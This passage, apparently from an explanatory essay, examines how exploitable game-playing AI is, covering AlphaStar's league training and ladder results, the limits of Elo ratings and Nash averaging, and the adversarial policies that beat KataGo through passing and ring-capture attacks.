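where x is the main agent's win rate against that opponent, and a higher p puts more weight on the hardest ones. Suppose p is 1 and a main agent beats three past players in 95%, 80% and 30% of games. Their weights are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, so the agent plays 74% of these games against the player that usually beats it. With equal weights it would play only a third of them against that player, and it could keep a good average while never learning to win the matchup.

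Three main exploiters trained solely to beat the current main agents. If an exploiter won less than 20% of the time, it could practise against earlier versions of the main agents. The league saved a copy of an exploiter once it beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after four billion training steps. The exploiter was then reset to the policy that imitated people, so that it would learn a new way to beat them. The main exploiters resembled the adversaries that researchers train against fixed programs, except that the main agents kept learning. They also reduced a problem with ordinary self-play, in which both players can misjudge the same positions, because each exploiter had its own network and did not necessarily share its opponent's errors.

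Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They trained against all past players, and the main exploiters did not target them, so their strategies could have many weaknesses as long as they worked against the other players.

The exploiters seem to have influenced details of AlphaStar's play. StarCraft players often protect a base with a wall of buildings and leave a gap for their own units. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO showed the interviewer a game in which AlphaStar plugged such a gap with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, credited this to reinforcement learning in general but especially to the exploiters, since one of them would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

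### What the league changed

Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods in a simplified setting that used one map, only the Protoss race and less training. The agents trained without exploiters. The table gives each agent's rating against a common set of test opponents and its lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
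|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest favoured | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current copy, half past versions with hardest favoured | 1,540 | 71% |

The plain self-play agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one of its older versions, while the combined method won 71% even in its worst pairing. Ratings alone would not have shown this weakness, because plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the combined method, a difference that means only slightly better than even odds.

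Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, with each side using its best mixture of agents, and the score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. They describe this score as a measure of exploitability, but it includes only opponents from the leagues being compared, so it doesn't account for strategies that none of those agents had discovered.

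In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents beat a growing share of 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of their training. These included building cannons near the enemy base and making flying units early. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs of robustness. The results against the 17 strategies are better evidence than the exploiters' decline, because each exploiter had a limited number of steps before its reset and may have missed weaknesses that take longer to find. However, the 17 strategies also came from agents that DeepMind had trained.

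### The ladder test

In July 2019, players on StarCraft II's European server could opt in to being matched against AlphaStar on the ladder, the game's public ranking system. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a notice from the game's publisher, Blizzard, explained that AlphaStar would play anonymously so that people would use their usual mix of strategies, and that it would not learn from these games. The normal matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents and maps.

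DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. The version that had only learned to imitate people played 30 games with each race and ranked above 84% of players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar played 60 games with each race and reached the top 0.5%. The final version played 30 games with each race. The table shows its ratings and how many games it won.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | All games | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
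|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

On average, these ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, and all three were at Grandmaster level, the highest league. TLO's rating at the time was about 6,336, a little above AlphaStar's best. But the samples are small. Eighteen wins in 30 games give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 77% for the true win rate against such opponents.

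According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players identified AlphaStar's anonymous accounts during the second stage after noticing that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays also showed actions that would be very hard or impossible for a person. The accounts had played 50 games when they were identified, and DeepMind ended the stage while their ratings were still rising.

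For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them. Because these accounts did not start from scratch, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the ratings themselves from the results and the opponents' ratings. To check the method, they applied it to TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with the 6,336 the game reported.

### What anonymity hid

Changing accounts helped DeepMind measure how well AlphaStar did against people who played normally. But it also kept players from easily recognising the program, studying its replays and preparing for another game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

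The small number of games was a further limitation. If an unusual strategy beat AlphaStar every time but only one opponent in 50 used it, the chance that it would not come up in 30 games is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If it came up once, the game would look like any other loss. The player might not know the opponent was a program, and in any case could not ask for a rematch. In OpenAI's Arena, by contrast, a team could repeat a successful plan and win ten games.

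The ladder results do not provide a useful lower bound on exploitability either. AlphaStar won at least 60% of its games with every race, so its ladder opponents did not beat it on average. Other opponents, or the same ones with time to practise, might have.

### Losses and recurring weaknesses

The final version lost 29 of its 90 games. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program to date but vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. MaNa said in a comment DeepMind published with the October results that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses". TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen AlphaStar make many mistakes, such as blowing up its own units with an area attack.

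Players who collected replays of suspected AlphaStar games gave more specific accounts. They reported that it scouted little, rarely changed its army to counter the opponent's, sometimes trapped its own units behind its buildings, and kept following plans that were already failing. Others thought it had trouble with air forces and long games. The complaints resemble MaNa's live game, where AlphaStar did not switch to a unit that could shoot down the transport.

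These accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled test. Players had to guess which games involved AlphaStar, some replays may have come from earlier versions, and people are more likely to share a strange game than an ordinary one. Still, several observers independently described rigid play, and two professionals who had played against AlphaStar also noticed mistakes. The evidence does not include a series of games in which somebody repeatedly beat the final version by using one of these weaknesses.

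Professionals had another chance to play AlphaStar in November 2019, around the time of BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention. Forum users, citing tweets by TLO, reported that AlphaStar beat Serral, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. If the report is accurate, AlphaStar may have been stronger than its ladder rating suggested. But five informal games were no better a test for weaknesses than the matches of December 2018.

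### The dispute over speed

Many spectators thought AlphaStar had won its first matches because it controlled its units faster and more precisely than a person can. Team Liquid's report compared some of AlphaStar's manoeuvres to those of bots with inhuman speed. In one game against MaNa, its stalkers defeated an army built around immortals, which normally beat stalkers. MaNa said afterwards that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's play and the reason for its victories.

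DeepMind argued in its January announcement that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. These averages are a poor comparison because people make many redundant clicks, and keys that rapidly repeat an action inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind later added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. It also pointed out that an agent limited to a camera view had become almost as strong in internal tests as one without that limit, which addresses AlphaStar's wider view of the map but not its click speed.

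DeepMind imposed stricter limits before the ladder test. The final version saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 264 per minute, although the game's counter may record one action as up to three. TLO said its control no longer felt superhuman. He advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper by Vinyals and colleagues, so he was not an independent judge.

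An experiment on the limits provides better evidence, and it makes it unlikely that the final version depended on extreme speed. Halving the permitted rate of actions lowered an agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may spend their training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. TLO similarly felt that, before the limits, agents often won with one favourite unit and one perfectly executed attack. The experiment does not measure AlphaStar's remaining advantage over people, because its opponents were other programs. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and it received exact numbers where people have to judge by eye.

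Such advantages can conceal strategic mistakes, because a program that wins most battles seldom loses because of a rigid plan. An opponent that combined AlphaStar's reflexes with MaNa's transport harassment might have won much more often than MaNa could.

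## Why ratings and win rates do not measure exploitability

OpenAI's Dota 2 program won more than 99% of its Arena games, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the players on its server. Both figures are averages over the opponents each program happened to face. Exploitability depends on the opponent who would do best against the program, and that opponent may not have been among them. A highly rated program can therefore still be as exploitable as the game allows.

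### The Elo formula

Most competitive games rate players with Arpad Elo's system or a close relative of it. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the predicted probability that the higher-rated player wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Turned around, this gives the lead that matches a win rate:

d = 400 · log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

On the Elo scale, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and a 99% win rate to about 798 points (400 · log₁₀ 99).

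After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the player's predicted chance of winning, and K is often 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player with a 99% chance of winning drops almost 32 points after a loss and gains about 0.3 after a win, so 99 wins make up for one loss. If the opponents all have the same rating, the player's rating is the same whether the losses are spread among them or all come against one person.

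*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings fitted to a table of results stop changing once each player's predicted total of wins equals their actual total. Tables with very different individual matchups can therefore produce identical ratings. For example, rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the rating formula predicts even odds for paper against rock.

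### A worked example

Suppose program X beats ordinary players 99% of the time but always loses to one rare strategy. Program Y beats ordinary players only 60% of the time, but it wins 55% of its games against both X and the rare strategy, and no opponent beats it more than half the time.

Each program plays 1,000 games, 999 against ordinary players and one against somebody who uses the rare strategy. All these opponents have a rating of 1,500. X can expect to win 98.9% of its games, which puts it 782 points above them. Y can expect to win 60.0%, which puts it 70 points above them. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and the players swap sides so that the game value is zero, the results are:

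| Program | Against ordinary players | Against the rare strategy | Rating | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 0% | 2,282 | 1 |
| Y | 60% | 55% | 1,570 | 0 |

X is rated 711 points higher than Y but has the highest possible exploitability, while Y is unexploitable. The rare strategy lowers X's rating by only 16 points. The formula predicts that X will win 98% of its games against Y, but it actually wins 45%. The two programs would have the same rating only if about 41% of their games were against the rare strategy, and an opponent trying to beat X would use it every time.

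Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, found a similar gap in competitive Pokémon, where each player brings a team of creatures to a battle. They rated agents in four groups, according to whether the trained agents had practised with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. They then took the highest-rated agent from each group and trained another program solely to beat it. After three million training steps, each exploiter won approximately 100% of its games with the pairing of teams that suited it best, though it may have been less successful with other teams. The agents were well short of superhuman, although the best one won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one.

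### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues separate what a rating can describe from what it must leave out. They replace each win probability p in the table with its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even matchup. The average of a player's log-odds against everyone in the table is that player's overall strength, r. Each entry then splits into two parts:

log-odds of i beating j = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ

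The difference in strength is the transitive part, and it corresponds to a difference in Elo ratings. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part. Elo predicts every matchup correctly only if all the remainders are zero. In rock-paper-scissors the averages are all zero, so the whole table is cyclic.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested Elo on a cycle that earlier research had found among three Go programs, two of them versions of the original AlphaGo. The version that used the value network beat the one that used the policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat the third program, Zen, in every game, yet Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three matchups. Adding two numbers per program to represent the cyclic part of the results gave the right favourite in all three.

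The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is clear, but under Elo, the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, and the split counts the shortfall as cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order of strength but log-odds that do not add up.

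A small cyclic part does not prove that a program is safe either, because the table includes only the players somebody has tested. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* points out that a player who seems dominated may belong to a partly visible cycle. If a table contains rock and paper but not scissors, it is perfectly transitive and paper looks unbeatable. The Pokémon results show that this matters in practice. With one team, Angliss and colleagues found a clear cycle in which the top-rated agent lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 51 points lower. The results became more transitive as the number of teams grew, but the exploiters still beat the top-rated agent in every group.

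### Nash averaging

Elo ratings also depend on how many similar players are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have the same rating. If a copy of C is added, B has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. Elo then rates B about 180 points above A and predicts that B will win 74% of its games against A, although B still wins only 1%.

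This problem also affects current research. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a training method for board games, reports that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly when other agents joined or left the pool, and gives Elo ratings only as supplementary information.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as an alternative. In their method, two people each pick a player from the table, or a mixture of players, and the payoff is the log-odds that one pick beats the other. An equilibrium of this game is a mixture that no player in the table beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. A player's score is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the cycle of A, B and C, each player gets a weight of one third and a score of zero.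 If a second copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third and all the scores stay at zero.

In the worked example, Y beats every other player in the table, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on Y. X loses narrowly to Y, so its score is slightly negative, and Nash averaging ranks the two programs in the same order as exploitability does. The rankings match only because the table includes Y. If it contained just X and the ordinary players, X would receive all the weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data, and they show that a small change in the results can change the weights sharply.

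*Deviation Ratings* (2025) generalises Nash averaging and keeps its protection against copies. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves a similar property for a method that picks a weighted mixture of candidates. Adding copies that are no better than the original does not change the weights of the other candidates. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), an equilibrium-based method produced less exploitable choices on two real benchmarks than a standard rating model related to Elo. These methods make a ranking less sensitive to which agents are in the pool, but they cannot account for an opponent nobody has tested.

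### The spinning-top hypothesis

If strong players rarely form cycles, the missing opponents may not matter much. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy playing tend to work this way. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies at that height form cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the equilibrium at its tip.

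There is a proof that the middle is wide. In Go, each player can start by placing stones on their own half of the board. The order of the stones can carry about 1,000 bits, enough for two strategies to identify each other and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Any pattern of results is therefore possible, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But strategies that waste moves and lose on purpose are weak. Stronger players have less room to do either, so their results should depend more on skill and less on style.

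If the hypothesis holds and there are almost no cycles near the tip, there is good reason to trust high ratings. Anyone who can beat a very strong program must also be very strong, and will beat most of the players that the program beats. Such an opponent would earn a high rating too, so the program's weakness would not stay hidden for long. A strategy that beats all the others would be close to an equilibrium strategy, and each rise in rating would bring a program closer to it. Cycles would also rarely disrupt plain self-play at this level.

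Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small versions of Go. They created about 1,000 agents per game by varying the depth of two standard search methods and the random choices the agents made. Some of the agents tried to lose. The team found an equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. In the real games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and small among the strongest agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reported the same pattern in chess, with strength measured by either rating or win rate.

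### Why a narrow top can hide a weakness

The experiments are weak evidence about programs like AlphaGo Zero. The Go boards measured only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, and the sample included no agents trained to beat one particular opponent. Including such agents can change which players share a cluster. In a table with only X and the ordinary players from the worked example, X alone forms the first cluster, so the top looks narrow. If the table also includes the rare strategy, and that strategy loses to ordinary players 90% of the time, then X beats ordinary players, they beat the rare strategy, and the rare strategy beats X, so all three belong to the same cluster. The equilibrium mixture then gives X a weight of 29%, less than the 36% it gives to ordinary players.

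On the full-size board, the adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained fit this pattern because they beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. The strong form of the hypothesis rules out such opponents. A weaker form, that cycles are rare among players trying to play well in general, may still be true. Ratings would then predict games between those players well, but a specialist could still beat a highly rated player.

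Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence from StarCraft II has a different problem. It comes from the agents in AlphaStar's league, and they acknowledge that the way DeepMind trained those agents shaped the pattern. Each agent had learned to beat earlier ones, which had never trained against it, so the earliest agents looked as if they were trying to lose. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) adds that the number of non-transitive relations in this data was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in games such as Hex. That does not fit well with a shape narrow at both ends.

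Czarnecki and colleagues also found games that do not fit the hypothesis. In Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields. Stronger players have to mix more strategies to stay unpredictable, so the clusters keep growing towards the top. Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, showed a similar pattern. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to treat a high poker rating as a sign of closeness to equilibrium, and the close results between Act1 and Slumbot, both highly exploitable, are another reason not to.

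### When ratings are informative

Elo was designed to predict results, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that it did this well even in datasets that did not fit its assumptions. One reason is that most pairs of players rarely meet, which leaves little data for fitting a more complicated model.

A high rating is better evidence of low exploitability if the opponents play in varied ways, look for weaknesses and can repeat whatever works. The rating must also be based on many games. If one opponent in 1,000 uses the strategy that beats the program, the program has to play about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of facing that strategy even once. Finally, play must be nearly transitive (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C), even when the pool includes specialists in beating particular programs. Researchers can check this only by adding such specialists to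 the pool.

Efficient ranking systems can make such weaknesses harder to notice. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard that ranks 39 language models on ten games. To save money, it schedules fewer games between two models once it is fairly clear which is stronger. Pairs rated at least 500 points apart played 15.5% of the permitted number of games, compared with 95.6% for pairs within 40 points. This is sensible for ranking, but it means less testing of the matchups where a weak player might reliably beat a strong one. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings depend on the pool of models and that the ratings assume a single number can summarise a model's strength.

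In small games, researchers can avoid the problem by calculating exploitability directly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it from exact best responses and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) measures exploitability in games with hidden information but uses ratings in games like chess and Go, where both players see everything.

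## Go programs from 2020: adversaries trained against a fixed opponent

Lee Sedol and the Arena teams had to find weaknesses by playing. In 2019, researchers began to automate this search by training a second program, an adversary, solely to beat one fixed opponent. The most successful adversary beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in 97% of games when KataGo ran at a superhuman setting. The adversary was otherwise so weak that a novice could beat it.

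### From robot contests to board games

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked programs that controlled simulated robots. The contests included a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots and a match in a round arena. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for up to 1.36 billion time steps, but this did not protect them from the adversaries. However, the victims were below human level, and Wang and colleagues note that an adversary in these contests can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. The results are therefore weak evidence about champion programs in board games, where small disturbances matter less.

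Timbers and colleagues tested stronger programs with a method called approximate best response, which extends the local best response method used in no-limit poker. It looks further ahead and replaces the assumption that nobody will bet again with a neural network that learns how good each position is against the program being tested.

In Go, where both players see the whole board, the method is AlphaZero's search, changed mainly to use the opponent's actual policy on the opponent's turns. If that policy is too slow to run thousands of times, researchers can train a network to imitate it. A poor imitation weakens the adversary, but the adversary's average result is still a lower bound on exploitability.

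The victim in Go was a replica of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. By the same calculation as for AlphaGo Master, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it.

The replica this adversary beat had never played a person, so its strength is unclear. Wang and colleagues used its results against other programs to estimate how strong it was at 800 visits. Their estimates ranged from about 300th in the world to slightly above Lee Sedol, depending on which program they started from.

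### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo was a more informative target because anyone can download it, along with copies from every stage of its training. The strongest network at the time took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is a day of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues let their adversary run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

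In ordinary self-play, a network learns from both sides' moves. The adversary learned only from its own turns in games against KataGo, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

Wang and colleagues also had to change AlphaZero's search, which uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's replies. An adversary that searched this way could reject a trap that works on KataGo, because its own network might suggest the move that refutes it, so they drew the replies from KataGo's policy network. If that network tends to leave a threat unanswered, the search mostly explores continuations in which KataGo doesn't respond to it, and the trap gets a good evaluation.

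This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search for every reply. That multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used, so the team trained with the less accurate version.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the finished KataGo, leaving it few wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues had blamed this problem for their failure against later versions of a chess program. Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against an early copy of KataGo and switched to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. In their second attack, once the adversary had caught up with the strongest network, they also raised KataGo's search in steps from one visit to 131,072. KataGo's training method helped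 too, because it trains a network to predict who will own each point on the board, which the network can learn even from lost games.

### The passing attack and the scoring rule

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, and the adversary passed too. The computer then gave the adversary points for its corner but gave KataGo none for areas where the adversary still had stones, so the adversary won.

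This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays roughly like a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

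The trick needed very little skill. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. But the trained adversary rarely won once KataGo used a little search. Even with the more accurate method of predicting KataGo's replies, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% against KataGo with 8 visits to 8% against KataGo with 16.

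One objection is that KataGo would have won under the scoring that people use. At the end of a game, human players normally agree which stones are dead, meaning the stones could not avoid capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. They would have removed the scattered stones. Some critics therefore suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to follow human custom.

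Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. The rules varied during KataGo's training, and the network received the ones that applied as an input. The test used the most common set of rules, although David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated that it made up only a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 20% if minor differences are ignored.

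The reply makes a convincing case that KataGo really lost, since exploitability depends on the rules in force and the network received those rules as input. The critics still have a point about how much the attack reveals, because an error about when to pass is not evidence that KataGo misjudges fights between stones, and a few dozen search visits correct it.

The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new adversary to beat it.

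### How the cyclic attack captures a ring

The second adversary won by capturing stones, so its wins did not depend on how the computer counted dead ones.

Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A surrounded group is still safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill either while the other is open.

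The adversary begins by placing a few stones in one quarter of the board, where they look dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo surrounds the dead-looking stones with a closed ring of its own stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Unless KataGo captures some of the adversary's stones inside or outside the ring, connects the ring to a safe group or secures two enclosed points, the adversary can fill the ring's remaining liberties and capture the whole ring.

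KataGo has plenty of time to prevent this. In one game, the adversary began setting up the inner stones on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves at any point before move 189, but it played elsewhere. The team's Go expert thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found those moves.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning had passed 90% before the tenth move of that game. In games like this, the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels around the ring.

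The capture usually decides the game by a wide margin. The team's web page *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The losses are heavy because the adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap.

### Win rates against deeper search

The table shows how the cyclic adversary did against the strongest KataGo network available before Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The adversary always used 600 visits.

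| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing allowed | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Yes | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Yes | 50 | 72% |

If each player took Black in half the games, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1.

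Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. KataGo's own search in the later training games used much of that compute. The adversary trained on about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. A copy saved when training had used only 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training already won 94% of its games against the version of KataGo with 4,096 visits and no early passing.

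Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate at that setting comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to make a program weaker than the same number of visits in a single thread. KataGo might therefore have done somewhat better with a slower search, but an hour per move is already impractical.

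Deeper search helped KataGo in some positions. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits. In each game, they examined the last position where KataGo could still have avoided defeat. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The adversary partly compensated for KataGo's deeper search by setting traps that KataGo had to spot further in advance. In 25 of its wins against low-search versions, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In 25 wins against the version with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

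These win rates probably understate the weakness, because the adversary also makes mistakes. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in five of those it reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. If it had won those five, its win rate would have been 92%. In all five positions, the adversary found the right move once its search predicted KataGo's replies more accurately.

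### Other programs and a human expert

Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs in some games: Leela Zero in 8 of 132 (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it mispredicted many of these opponents' moves.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after he studied the adversary's games and played the attack himself without a computer's help. According to the team's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

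Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it nine handicap stones, so the bot had nine stones on the board before he made his first move. A top human player with that advantage would be practically certain to beat any human or program. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, and for Leela Zero that bound was loose. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, which used at most 40,000 visits per move, but Pelrine, who could adapt the idea to a different opponent, beat it even at 100,000. Other people have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wu and many others in the computer Go community have also confirmed the weakness, so the evidence no longer depends on the team's own games.

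But the attack did not work on every network. An adversary that beat KataGo's strongest network without search did badly against a small network from early in KataGo's training. The team's expert thought the small network made many defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners often do, and that some of them happened to save the group. He did not think it was any better at judging the trap.

### A novice-level player that beats KataGo

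Games against people show that the cyclic adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's compute, did not beat KataGo by being a better Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and the paper's lead author, beat it by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with each colour. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

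The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search predicted that people would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacks transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. Better predictions might have won it a few more games, but its play was generally so poor that they probably wouldn't have made it a strong player.

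Elo ratings cannot describe these results. A 97.3% win rate implies a lead over KataGo of

400 · log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623 points.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits would be rated about 4,500 on a scale where the best human player had 3,845. The adversary beat an even stronger setting, so its rating would have to be above 5,100. The Elo formula would then give the best human player less than one chance in 1,500 of beating the adversary, yet a novice won both his games against it.

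No other set of Elo ratings solves the problem, because the rating differences around a cycle of players must add up to zero. The adversary leads KataGo by 623 points, KataGo leads the best human by at least 655, the best human leads the novice, and the novice leads the adversary. All four differences are positive, and the first two alone add up to at least 1,278 points.

This is strong evidence against the strong form of the spinning-top hypothesis, that top-level Go is nearly transitive against any opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments on tiny boards could not have revealed this cycle, because the adversary builds its rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

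The weaker form, which covers only players who try to play well in general, is still plausible, and the estimates of KataGo's strength depend on it. Wang and colleagues started with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and added up the Elo differences from one program to the next until they reached KataGo. That sum would be an unreliable estimate of KataGo's strength if ordinary matches between strong programs were badly non-transitive.

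KataGo's earlier record also fits the weaker form. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had seldom needed to defend one. Once the adversary had shown how to build them, a human expert could build one in almost every game.

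## Attempts to close the weakness in Go programs

David Wu responded to the ring attack by adding positions that contain rings to KataGo's training. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games have started from these positions instead of an empty board. KataGo still plays both sides, but its training now regularly includes evaluating whether a ring will survive.

This remedy stopped the original cyclic adversary but not retrained versions of it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the remedy and two defences of their own, and found successful attacks against all three. They chose Go as a favourable case for defence because the programs play far better than people, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and a novice can learn to stop the cyclic attack from a short explanation.

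### Practice positions for KataGo

Wu wrote the first practice positions by hand, modelling them on the adversary's games, and 0.08% of self-play games started from them. He added more as online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, and the adversary eventually stopped winning.

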